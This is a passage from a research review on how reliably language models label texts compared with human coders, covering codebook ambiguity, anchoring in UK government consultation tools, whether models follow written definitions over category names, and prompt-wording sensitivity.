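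Nakamura and colleagues then tried to make one of the 14 tasks less ambiguous. The task was to find passages about an adversary's domestic politics in records of American officials' advice to presidents during Cold War crises, and the three coders had an alpha of only about 0.27. The researchers rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and a rule for mixed cases, and the coders and models labelled the same 100 passages again. Alpha among the coders rose to 0.64. Several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders, but two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before, apparently because they couldn't handle the longer rules.

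The human coders may have improved partly through practice, since they had seen the passages before and had written the new rules themselves. Practice cannot explain the models' gains, because the models started afresh each time. This was only one of 14 tasks, but the result supports the advice to improve the codebook before blaming the coder.

Disagreement indicates ambiguity only when the readers are paying attention. Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, each of whom labelled 20 texts from one study. The workers disagreed more on the texts that divided the models, as expected, but they agreed with the three students less than the models did throughout. On the easy texts in the two specialist fields, where experts agreed 93% of the time, crowd workers agreed with each other only 60% of the time. Those texts were not ambiguous to anyone else, so carelessness or lack of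 background is a more likely cause of the workers' disagreement.

### When reviewers see the model's answer first

The largest comparison of a model with human readers comes from the UK government, which runs around 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. The Incubator for AI, a government team, built a tool called Consult that uses language models to propose a list of themes for each question. Once officials have approved the list, the tool assigns themes to every response. The team's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on reforming health and disability benefits, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses.

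In the first of two phases, two reviewers separately checked 1,000 responses to each of 17 questions. They gave identical themes to 65% of the responses, and the F1 score between them was 0.710. In the second phase, one reviewer checked each of another 70,738 responses. The reviewer left the tool's themes unchanged for 73% of them, and the F1 score between tool and reviewer was 0.816. Incubator for AI concluded that the tool's themes matched the reviewers' themes more closely than the reviewers' themes matched each other.

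But each reviewer saw the response with the tool's themes already ticked, and changed the ticks if necessary. This alone can produce the reported result, because two people who edit the same list often end up further from each other than from the original. Suppose the tool gives a response themes A and B, then one reviewer adds C and the other adds D. The tool's list has an F1 of 0.8 with each reviewer's list, but the reviewers' lists have an F1 of only 0.67 with each other. The tool gets the higher score even though both reviewers thought it had missed a theme.

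Officials also gave feedback on the themes between the two phases, so the figures of 0.710 and 0.816 may be based on different lists of themes.

Seeing an answer first can also influence a reader's judgement, which psychologists call anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this by asking 410 crowd workers to mark themes in excerpts from community conversations in New York and Boston. Some worked unaided, and others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1 70B, both since superseded. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. People who saw suggestions adopted them so often that the overall mix of labels changed significantly. Scoring the models against these assisted labels also significantly raised their measured performance. The suggestions did not save time, but most groups who saw them felt more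 confident in their answers.

Those workers were not civil servants, and officials who know a policy may be less swayed by suggestions. The Consult reviewers did change the tool's suggestions, adding 19,047 themes and removing 6,498. However, they spent a median of 19 seconds on each response, which is enough to read a short comment but leaves little time to consider every theme the tool did not tick.

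One set of responses in the same evaluation gave a very different result. An outside campaign had gathered answers to three of the questions through its own website. When two reviewers checked these, the tool's F1 score was about 0.46 with one and 0.42 with the other, compared with 0.48 between the reviewers. In the later phase, with a single reviewer, the score rose to about 0.86. Incubator for AI calls the results encouraging overall but does not explain the increase, and the tool seems unlikely to have improved that much between phases. The first figures show that reviewers can reject much of the tool's output.

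#### A blind test

The UK's Department for Transport and the Alan Turing Institute built a similar tool on Google's Gemini models and tested it both ways. In the blind test, people and the tool labelled the responses independently. In the live test, researchers corrected the tool's labels. *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.75 for the blind test (11 questions, about 9,100 responses) and 0.93 for the live test (7 questions, 720 responses).

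Anchoring doesn't explain all of that gap, because the two tests used different questions. But people tend to approve finished work when they check it, whether a model or a colleague did it, and the human coding in the blind test illustrates this. For one question, two of the department's researchers coded 50 responses separately, and their agreement was 0.77 on kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. For two other questions, each researcher reviewed a tenth of the responses that the other had already coded, and their agreement was 0.99.

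Over 8,598 responses, the evaluation also found a kappa of 0.56 between the tool and people, and 0.52 between people. This looks similar to the result of Nakamura and colleagues and has the same weakness, because crowd workers with some training supplied nearly all the human labels. The exception in the blind data is the question that the two researchers coded separately. They had built the codebook together on an earlier batch of 50 responses and discussed new themes as they came up. Kappa was 0.77 between the two researchers, well above the 0.60 between them and the tool.

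That result covers only one question and 50 responses, but an earlier test of Consult points in the same direction. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Consult*, two policy advisers who had worked on a past consultation each labelled 200 responses to three questions, with a senior adviser's answers as the standard. The advisers matched the senior adviser's themes 70% to 73% of the time, and the tool 62%. The advisers matched each other only 62% of the time, so the task was hard for them as well. At the time, the tool ran on GPT-4o, which has since been superseded, and a current model might close the gap. None of these evaluations tested a recent model blind against a well-trained team on a large sample, the comparison that would matter most to a researcher deciding whether to replace such a team.

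A moderate score may be good enough for these tools, because officials mainly want to know which themes came up most often. In the blind test, the tool's ranking of themes correlated with the human ranking at 0.86 overall, but at only 0.51 on one question where many themes were about equally common. The tool found 90% of the themes that people had assigned, but only 71% of the themes it assigned matched theirs. Researchers in the live test occasionally noticed a similar tendency to assign extra themes, and said the tool could "read too much between the lines".

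Both departments also looked for differences between groups of respondents. Consult's F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability and 0.815 for those who did not. This check has the same weakness as the main result, because errors the reviewer overlooked count as correct labels. The transport department used blind labels for its check and found only small differences, with no consistent pattern across questions.

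### Texts with a clear answer

If ambiguity causes much of the disagreement, removing ambiguous texts should bring agreement close to 100%. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) roughly tests this with ContentBench, a benchmark of 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research. A model must sort each post into one of five categories: sincere praise, sincere criticism, sarcastic criticism, a neutral question or a description of procedure. A post entered the benchmark only if three strong models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) all gave it the same label. The best cheap models then matched these labels 97% to more than 99% of the time, and could label 50,000 posts for one to about five dollars. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Gilardi and colleagues had used, matched 79.6% of the labels on the half of the benchmark with equal numbers of each category.

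Despite its title, the benchmark does not compare models with human coders. Models chose all 1,000 labels, and Haman read through them to catch obvious mistakes. Two of the three judging models had also written the posts. One of those two was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the four highest scores went to other Gemini models, possibly in part because they are related to it. The safest conclusion is that by September 2025 cheap models could reproduce the labels expensive ones chose for texts with one fairly obvious meaning.

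Researchers who write a systematic review, which brings together all the studies on a medical question, first sort through hundreds or thousands of titles and abstracts to find the few that qualify. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* gives several reasons why models should suit this task. The texts are short and standardised, the decision is usually yes or no, and the criteria are fixed in advance. A model also judges each abstract separately, so its standards don't drift over a long list as a person's can.

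*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* tested three models on five reviews, each with 485 to 3,966 candidate studies, of which 20 to 70 were eligible. The researchers refined their prompts to avoid missing eligible studies, even if that meant keeping some unsuitable ones. At the title and abstract stage, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found 90% to 100% of the studies that human reviewers had accepted, and cut the reviewers' workload by 62% to 97%. Qwen 2.5 found only 77% to 89%. All three models are old by the standards of 2026.

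A recall of 90% means missing two studies in a review with 20 eligible ones, which could change a conclusion about a treatment. The figures are also calculated by treating the human decisions as correct, so they cannot show whether a second human reviewer would have missed fewer studies.

### Where agreement is lower

In the political science studies, models agreed less with people on tasks where people agreed less with each other. Nakamura and colleagues agreed with each other on 93% of texts when the subject was taxes, but on only 64% when they looked for an adversary's domestic politics with the first codebook, and on 53% when they judged whether a speech used emotive rhetoric. Tone and broad political themes require more interpretation than a concrete topic does. A better codebook can help, but if it doesn't, a researcher may have to accept that the concept is too vague to give each text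 a single label.

Sarcasm used to belong in this group and partly still does. The 59 models that Haman tested recognised, on average, 52% of sarcastic posts, compared with 93% to 96% of posts in the other categories. A typical sarcastic post praised a study for a tiny effect that was barely statistically significant, and most models took the praise literally. Several recent models recognised every post in a set of 500 written to be difficult, while Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, recognised 4%. The sarcasm in those posts was clear enough for three models to agree on it. According to research that Haman cites, people are also unreliable judges of sarcasm in real posts.

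It is more worrying when models cannot do a task that people can do consistently. Haman's review mentions several areas where models have fallen short, including legal reasoning, languages with little text available for training, and the analysis of how news stories frame an issue. Many of these results come from models that are now out of date. In a more recent study, Goodall and colleagues (2026) had models label hundreds of excerpts from ethnographic writing, in which anthropologists describe how a community lives. The models were far too inaccurate to rely on, even for features on which human coders agreed strongly, so ambiguity cannot explain those errors. To detect this kind of failure, a researcher needs at least two people to label part of the sample before they see the model's labels.

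## Do models apply the written definition or their own idea of the category?

A model that agrees with human coders may have applied the codebook or may have gone by the everyday meaning of the category names, so researchers have tested models with altered codebooks. Small models mostly fail these tests when a definition conflicts with a familiar name. The strongest models of 2026 nearly always follow a short definition that contradicts ordinary usage, but most tests with long, realistic codebooks have used smaller or older models.

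### Four ways to alter a codebook

The hunger strike example from He and colleagues shows how these tests work. PLOVER labels the strike differently depending on whether the activist announces it, carries it out or ends it. In this example, the report describes a strike that took place, so the correct label is PROTEST. The last row of this table is an invented revision, but researchers have run the tests in the other rows.

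| Change to the codebook | Correct label for the strike | What a wrong label suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the order of the entries | PROTEST | The position of an entry affects the label |
| Replace the names with LABEL_1, LABEL_2 and so on | The placeholder attached to the protest definition | The model depended on the names |
| Give the protest definition the name MOBILIZE | MOBILIZE | The familiar name outweighs the definition |
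| Restrict protest to public gatherings | Anything but PROTEST | The model keeps the everyday boundary |

A model that ignored the definitions and used only the category names might well pass the reordering test. Stable labels are therefore only weak evidence that a model follows the definitions, while unstable labels are much stronger evidence that it does not.

A neutral name such as "LABEL_7" means nothing by itself, so the model has to use the definition. But it can still match the definition's general subject to the text and overlook the exclusions. Swapping the names makes each name contradict its definition, which shows whether the model follows the name or the definition. Narrowing or widening a definition is closest to what researchers do when they revise a codebook, but it takes the most work to test properly because somebody has to label the texts again under the new definition.

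### Early models and irrelevant instructions

Before anyone ran these tests on codebooks, Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested whether models needed sensible instructions to decide if one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates to join the two sentences. Some asked the right question, such as whether the second sentence could be inferred from the first. Others asked about something else, such as whether the text was sports news, and some contained only an irrelevant remark about boiling bonito flakes for stock.

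In most of the experiments, the models also received 4 to 256 solved examples. Every model tested, including GPT-3, learned the task as fast with the irrelevant remark as with a proper instruction. The choice of answer words, such as "yes" and "no", mattered much more than the meaning of the instruction.

The solved examples probably explain much of this result, because a model can learn a task from them whatever the instruction is. Without examples, only the instruction-tuned models of the T0 family did much better than chance. The version with 3 billion parameters did about equally well with proper and misleading questions. T0++, which was trained on more datasets, was the only model whose scores differed significantly between all the kinds of prompt, although Webson and Pavlick thought it still did too well with the misleading ones. These models are long out of date, but later studies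 also found that the answer words can have more influence than the instructions.

### Small models with real codebooks

Halterman and Keith describe a five-stage procedure for researchers who want to use a model as a coder. The researcher first puts the codebook into a regular format, with a name, definition, clarifications and examples for each category, and then runs tests that need no human labels. Next, the researcher labels a small set of texts by hand to measure the model's accuracy, and then studies its errors. If the model is still not good enough, the last stage is to train it further on texts that people have coded.

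The procedure includes seven behavioural tests. Three check basic abilities: whether the model returns only valid labels, can name the category when shown a definition copied from the codebook, and can label the codebook's own examples. The other four check how the model responds to reordering, neutral category names, swapped category names and an added exclusion.

For the exclusion test, the researchers added a rule to the codebook that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to the document. The label should change only when both additions are present. To pass, the model must label the document correctly with both additions, with only one, and with neither. A person would find this rule odd but easy to follow, which makes the test fairer than swapping category names.

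Halterman and Keith tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on the codebook for BFRS, the dataset on political violence in Pakistan. Three did well on the basic tests, so they could find the right entry when asked. But all four changed some labels when the order of the entries changed. Only Llama-8B and Mistral-7B went on to the later tests. Both did poorly on the elephant test, and their scores fell when the category names were swapped or replaced with neutral ones.

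Their accuracy with an unaltered codebook was also too low for most research. The table gives weighted F1 scores, which are averages of the categories' F1 scores, weighted by the number of texts in each category.

| Texts | Categories | Always choosing the commonest category | Mistral-7B with the codebook | Mistral-7B after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence in Pakistan (BFRS) | 12 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
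| US protests (Crowd Counting Consortium) | 8 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Party manifestos | 142 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

Some errors suggest that Mistral-7B did not apply the written definitions. It labelled a manifesto sentence in favour of education funding as support for welfare, although the codebook excludes education from that category. It labelled a news report with the word "rally" in its first sentence as RALLY, although the event fitted the definition of a demonstration. In one comparison, deleting the definitions from a codebook that the researchers had already shortened raised the model's score.

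#### Political events in 2026

He and colleagues ran similar tests with PLOVER on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, first measuring how much the codebook helped. The models' average macro-F1 was 0.457 with only the names of the 15 categories, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with a full codebook that included examples and rules for difficult cases. The gain was much smaller when the models only had to separate cooperation from conflict, from 0.893 to 0.914. The models therefore made some use of the written rules, mainly where the category names alone were ambiguous.

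However, when the researchers reversed the entries of the full codebook, an average of 21.2% of the labels changed, or about 66 of the 312 reports in this test. Accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, because about as many labels became right as became wrong. Comparing the accuracy of the two versions would therefore not have shown how much their labels differed.

When neutral placeholders replaced the category names, the models still reached a weighted F1 of 0.519 with the full codebook, compared with 0.152 with one labelled example per category and no definitions. So even small models can match texts to definitions when the category names are uninformative.

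When the researchers swapped the category names, the models nearly always failed to follow the written definitions. F1 ranged from 0.064 to 0.191, depending on how the researchers presented the codebook, and was 0.081 with the full version. In one case, the altered codebook used the name AID for the definition of a threat. The text described a North Korean threat to shell a Christmas tree, so the correct answer was AID, but the model answered THREATEN.

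These low scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers changed only the name at the head of each entry. The general instructions still used the original names, for instance in a rule that a "protest to request" something should be labelled PROTEST, and in the example answers AGREE, THREATEN and ASSAULT. Some definitions also mentioned other categories by their old names. A model that labelled the hunger strike PROTEST therefore followed one part of the prompt and contradicted another. He and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate the effect of a familiar word from that of conflicting directions, and that larger models may behave differently.

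#### Keeping the old label or losing the thread

A low score on swapped names can mean that the model applied the names' usual meanings or that the altered codebook caused other errors. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) counted these outcomes separately. They used the same three collections as Halterman and Keith and gave every definition the name of a different category. Mistral-7B labelled 1,000 documents from each collection under ten such rearrangements. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B, which is also superseded, labelled 200 documents from each under one rearrangement.

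| Texts and model | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label | Chose some other label |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protests, Mistral-7B | 11% | 56% | 32% |
| US protests, Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 57% | 18.5% |
| Violence in Pakistan, Mistral-7B | 13% | 21% | 65% |
| Violence in Pakistan, Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | 45% | 30.5% |
| Party manifestos, Mistral-7B | 3% | 30% | 58% |
| Party manifestos, Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 49.5% | 50.5% |

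(The remaining answers from Mistral-7B were not valid labels.)

On the Pakistani reports, the small model usually chose a label that neither version of the codebook supported, which looks more like confusion than reliance on the everyday meaning. The larger model made fewer errors of this kind and followed the new definitions more often on two of the three collections, but it also kept the original label at least as often as the small model did. Increasing model size, at least up to 70 billion parameters, did not make the written definition reliably override the everyday meaning.

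This test shares some of the weakness of the test by He and colleagues. According to the BFRS entry for riots, for example, a clash with the police belongs under violent political demonstrations, and Mishra and colleagues left such clarifications unchanged when they moved the names.

They also tested the further training that Halterman and Keith recommend, training Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B separately on each of the three collections. All six trained models became more accurate with the original codebook. With the rearranged codebooks, all six kept the original label more often than before, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Only one showed a reliable increase in how often it followed the new definitions, and that increase was 2 points.

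Small models' scores after training, such as 0.82 on the Pakistani reports, may therefore be weak evidence that they apply the codebook's definitions. The models may have learned how a particular team labelled a particular kind of text. This is useful to a researcher who wants more labels of the same kind, but a disadvantage to one who has just revised a definition.

Labelled examples in the prompt had a similar effect. For each new document, Mishra and colleagues put the most similar training texts in the prompt with their labels. When the definitions had new names but the examples kept the old labels, Mistral-7B's F1 for the new names was about 0.02. When the examples had the new labels too, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the collection. So the model could use a familiar word in an unfamiliar sense when the prompt included examples of that use. A researcher who revises a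 definition should also correct every example in the prompt that illustrates the old one.

Names also influence models' choices outside political texts. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) covers small models built to choose from a fixed list of options. An ordinary language model with 1.5 billion parameters, tested for comparison, lost about 55 percentage points of accuracy when an option's name and definition conflicted.

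### Narrower and wider definitions

Swapping names tests whether a model will give a word a meaning the word has never had. Researchers more often need a model to use a word somewhat more narrowly or broadly than usual, and models are better at this.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested nine models on collections of online comments that people had labelled as toxic, hateful or offensive. The models ranged from Mistral-7B to DeepSeek-V3, and all have since been superseded. Each collection had its own definition, and the researchers gave the models definitions from other sources. Some of these were narrow and covered only attacks on people for their race, religion, gender or a similar trait. Others were broad, such as one from gaming that covered any disruptive behaviour.

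The models responded to the change. Compared with the original labels, they flagged fewer comments under the narrow definitions, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and more under the broadest ones, by 9 to 13. This is evidence against the idea that models ignore a codebook's definitions and label only by the category's name.

Flagging fewer comments under a narrower definition does not show that the models changed the right labels. If one comment insulted a player's skill and another used an ethnic slur, a model following the narrow definition should stop flagging the insult but still flag the slur. A model that became more reluctant to flag anything would also flag fewer comments, but it would miss some slurs. Casanova and colleagues did not have people relabel the comments under the borrowed definitions, so their figures cannot show whether the models applied the new rule carefully or changed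 how strict they were overall.

When a model had labelled a comment wrongly with only the category's name to go on, adding the right definition, examples or both corrected 34.8% of the errors. This fell to 20.8% when the model had reported more than 90% confidence in its wrong answer. The model seems to have kept applying its own idea of toxicity, but the errors are disagreements with the dataset's labels, which may not match the dataset's stated definition very well. One of the borrowed definitions even gave slightly higher accuracy than the correct ones, 82.6% against 82.0%. In some of the uncorrected errors, the model may have applied the definition better than the original coders did.

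Another of their results supports Halterman and Keith's expectation that models do best where a codebook is close to their existing idea of the category. The researchers asked each model to explain in its own words what makes a comment toxic, and measured how closely the explanation matched each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to label that dataset more accurately. The correlation was 0.41 across 54 pairs of models and datasets, after adjusting for dataset difficulty. This moderate correlation does not prove that the model's prior idea caused the difference in accuracy. But comparing explanations with a definition is easy and needs no labelled texts, so a researcher could use it to narrow down the candidate models.

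The models' reported confidence did not help identify a wrong definition. It averaged between 85% and 91% for every definition and was highest for one of the narrow borrowed ones. A model cannot detect that a researcher pasted in the wrong definition from a codebook, so its confidence can only refer to the definition it was given.

#### Definitions that are plainly wrong

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, tested GPT-4, Llama-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B with correct and false definitions. One task was again to decide whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one false definition, a "contradiction" was a sentence that must be true if the first one is.

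On the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, Llama-3 scored 0.36 with correct definitions and 0.08 with false ones, so the definitions clearly influenced its answers. They seem to have had little effect on Phi-3, which scored 0.23 and 0.22. GPT-4 declined to answer when the definitions were false. This is good for researchers, because a refusal alerts them to a mistake in the codebook that a plausible label would hide.

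Correct definitions did not always help. On this familiar task, GPT-4 scored higher with no definitions (0.86) than with the experts' definitions (0.80). On a more specialised task, sorting mental health posts by the aspect of well-being they concern, the experts' definitions raised its score from 0.41 to 0.46. This fits the idea that a definition helps most when a model's own idea of the category is vague.

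The same study also swapped definitions between labels, and GPT-4's score on the sentence task fell only from 0.83 to 0.74. The results are hard to interpret because the paper's main text does not make clear whether the researchers still counted the original labels as correct or moved the correct answers along with the definitions. The small fall means that GPT-4 mostly ignored the swapped definitions in the first case, but mostly followed them in the second. The paper's discussion of one example suggests that the researchers kept the original labels.

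### Stronger models

Tests on more capable models have mostly used short redefinitions instead of codebooks. Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Ignore Definitions*, wrote 30 questions about logic and digital circuits for Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Some redefined a standard symbol or component. In Boolean algebra, for example, AB normally means "A and B", but one question defined it as "A or B". ChatGPT and Gemini simplified the expression under the usual meaning. Claude answered that question correctly, but when another question described a NAND gate that behaved like an AND gate, it kept to the standard behaviour.

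Claude and ChatGPT each answered six of the seven questions with redefinitions correctly (86%), and Gemini answered five (71%). A single question changes a score by 14 points. The test shows that capable models could still make this mistake in early 2026, but not how often. Newer models have since replaced all three.

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, ran a much larger test on current models, using 1,244 questions written by people. Each question gave a word a new meaning and asked something that depended on it. GPT-6 Astra followed the new meaning in 99.8% of cases, GPT-5.6 Terra in 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheaper model, in only 63.0%. When the researchers removed the redefinition, the two OpenAI models went back to the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so the definition had clearly changed their answers.

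These results suggest that at least some language models can set a familiar meaning aside. But answering a question with one redefined word is far easier than applying a codebook with fifteen competing definitions, several of which fit the text. In a task closer to using a codebook, Wu and Xiao asked GPT-5.6 Terra 1,500 questions about commercial contracts, with and without the contract's own definition of a key term. Without the definition, the model got 320 questions wrong. Adding it corrected 163 of these answers but made 83 correct answers wrong.

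Models had drafted these questions and their answers, and some were faulty. One of the researchers reviewed 27 questions from the study and found that the sources supported only 10 of the stored answers, though most of the 27 were chosen because the models that checked them had disputed the answer. Some of the model's apparent failures were probably faults in the questions. The definition alone may also have lacked necessary information, because contracts define terms by reference to other clauses and exhibits.

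A harder test would give a current frontier model two full codebooks that define "protest" differently, with human labels for both. The model's labels should change for the texts that the two definitions classify differently and stay the same for the rest.

### Categories that nobody defined

A model can't follow a definition that is missing from its prompt. Wu and Xiao also studied this situation. In one of their examples, a distribution agreement defines "Trademarks" as only the names listed in an exhibit, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only the reporting clause will probably say that the distributor must report use of a similar name that is not on the list, which is a sensible reading of the clause but wrong under the contract.

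A controlled test used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, in which some terms were common words with new meanings. Without the definitions, GPT-6 Astra answered 36.5% of the questions about these words incorrectly, compared with 4.2% for words used in their normal sense. When it was given an explanation based on the correct definitions, its error rate across all questions fell from 18.2% to 1.8%.

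Asking again does not reliably expose such errors. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 questions wrong at the first attempt, and on 93 of them it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further attempts. For redefined common words, its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating wrong answers from right ones. Accuracy was 70% with no definition, 71% when the model first wrote its own, and 97% with the source's definition.

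A codebook can define a category and still leave some cases unclear. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a codebook for politicians' statements with separate categories for claiming credit, sharing credit and plain description. The codebook did not say whether politicians are claiming credit when they describe a good result they helped bring about. Two models seem to have interpreted this case differently, and so made different errors on the same group of statements. Comparing models can reveal such a gap, but only the researcher can decide what the codebook should say.

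Undefined categories have also played a part in government decisions. In the United States, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, asked ChatGPT whether humanities grants related to "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) without defining the term. The American Historical Association and other organisations sued over the cancellation of grants. In *Major Update in our NEH Lawsuit*, the association says that the plaintiffs asked the court in March 2026 to decide the case without a trial, and that testimony and records from the case detail DOGE staff's role in the cancellations.

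In May 2026 a judge ruled that DOGE's grant terminations were unlawful. Staff had described using ChatGPT and DEI keywords to make the cuts, and the judge said DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics to end grants on a large scale (ABC News, *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*, 2026).

Judging whether ChatGPT answered such a question accurately requires knowing what "DEI" was supposed to cover. A grant for a history of school segregation, for example, belongs in the category if DEI means any project concerned with race, but not if it means programmes that give some groups preference in hiring or admissions. Even a more capable model could not have determined which meaning was intended, and its answer would have looked equally confident either way.

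A written definition would have let people check the labels and see and challenge the rule, but it would not necessarily have made the decisions lawful. If the rule had selected grants because they concerned race or gender, a model that followed it perfectly would have reproduced the fault the judge found.

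## Do changes that should not matter alter the answer?

Two researchers who share a definition will rarely write the same prompt, but a careful human coder should give much the same labels from either version. Language models are less consistent. Recent models handle most rewordings of a clear request, but in two studies from 2026, rewording the prompt changed clearly more labels than rerunning the original.

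### Formatting and scoring

Sclar, Choi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2024). They varied only details such as capital letters, spaces and separators, and found that accuracy ranged from 0.036 to 0.804, as cited by Liu in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026). The models they used are now long out of date.

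Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A common program for scoring multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities the model gives each option letter as the next word. If the model was about to write a full sentence, it may give every letter a low probability, and tiny differences between those probabilities then decide its score.

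Hua and colleagues put questions from six benchmarks to seven models, using 12 templates for each benchmark. Under the usual scoring, the small model Gemma 2 scored between 25% and 90% on one set of science questions, depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second model graded the written answers against the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

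This explains most of the swing in average scores, but not every change in individual answers. People also marked the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. For 73% of these questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong across the 12 templates. On GPQA Diamond, a hard science test, that share was only 52%. A stable average is enough for comparing models, but not for labeling individual texts.

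Vague prompts are another cause of this sensitivity. Many early tests used GPT-3-style prompts, which supplied a text and left the model to work out the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten prompts of this kind with ten that stated the task and the possible answers. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% across the vague prompts and by 2% to 3% across the clear ones.

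The models tested had only 3 to 13 billion parameters. On a set of news articles, clear prompts sometimes did worse than vague ones. Adding two labelled examples per category gave the most consistent improvement. The extreme figures from early studies are therefore a poor guide to how a current model behaves with full instructions.

### Rewording a labelling task

Liu kept the formatting constant and wrote 20 wordings of the instructions for each of two labelling tasks. In one task, a model sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for: a number, location, person, description, entity or abbreviation. GPT-4o mini was right 80.8% of the time with the best wording, an instruction to examine the question's meaning and identify the type of answer. It was right 54.6% of the time with the worst, a chattier version that began "If someone asks the following question". Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy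 ranged from 39.2% to 75.6%.

Both models have been superseded. The two GPT-4o mini prompts listed the categories without defining them, which left the model to draw the line between "description" and "entity", and a change of phrasing could easily shift that line. Results varied much less in the other task, rating how true public statements were. Liu suggests that factual knowledge steadied the answers. However, that task's agreement measure gave partial credit for neighbouring ratings, which makes the labels look more stable.

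Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared rewording with two useful baselines. Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, scored summaries, chatbot replies and answers to questions, using five versions of each prompt. The table gives agreement as kappa:

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt, repeated runs | 0.89 |
| Different people, reworded instructions | 0.80 |
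| Same model, reworded prompts | 0.40 |

(The last figure is the average in the paper's detailed results. Its text also gives a lower one, 0.24.)

Some of the rewordings probably changed the task slightly. One prompt asked whether a reply was "understandable", and its variant asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". A dense reply could be understandable without being easy to comprehend. But the people in the study worked from the same variants and still agreed far more often. The models were most consistent when they checked whether a given text supported an answer (0.69), and much less consistent when they judged the overall quality of a conversation (0.26).

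Both studies recommend running several wordings of a prompt and combining the results. Liu found that a majority vote over ten prompts raised average accuracy by about 9% and made the labels far more reproducible, at ten times the cost. Subasic and colleagues got 86% of the benefit of combining five prompts for about twice the cost of a single prompt. Voting cannot make up for a definition that the prompts leave out.

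### Ten versions of one request

Scoring is less of a problem when a program can check exactly what the prompt asked for. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such checks in IFEval++, which is built from the IFEval benchmark. IFEval++ has 541 cases, each with an original prompt and nine variants. Three variants reword the original, three add a harmless condition and three change the constraint or the task.

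One original prompt is a request for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleeping well. One variant rewords this as a "blog-style article" of the same length. Another adds that a blank line should separate the paragraphs, an instruction the checking program ignores. A third changes the length to around 450 words.

The measure, reliable@k, is the share of cases in which a model passes all k prompts. A single failure among the ten therefore counts the same as ten failures. Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, and these four show the range:

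| Model | Original only | Original and 3 rewordings | Original and 3 with an added condition | Original and 3 with a changed constraint or task | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 90.4% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.1% | 88.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 48.4% | 41.0% | 37.8% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 41.4% | 33.3% | 34.2% | 22.2% |

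GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, lost 17.5 percentage points, or 18.3% of its original score. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, lost 61.8% of its original score. Newer models have since superseded all four.

A model can pass a high share of individual prompts and still have a low reliable@10, the share of cases in which it passes all ten prompts. Suppose a model works through 100 cases of ten prompts each and fails one prompt in each of 22 cases. It passes 978 of the 1,000 prompts, or 97.8%, but its reliable@10 is only 78%. If a model had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each prompt, it would pass all ten in about 66% of cases (0.959¹⁰). GPT-5 did better than 66%, which suggests that its failures were concentrated in certain difficult cases.

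Some failures also occur because the altered prompt sets a different task. "Around 450 words" is a harder target than "at least 400", and a person might also meet one and miss the other. The column for rewordings is the fairest test because only the phrasing changes. GPT-5 failed the original prompt in about 4% of cases, and failed at least one of four equivalent wordings in about 10%. The weakness is real but much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

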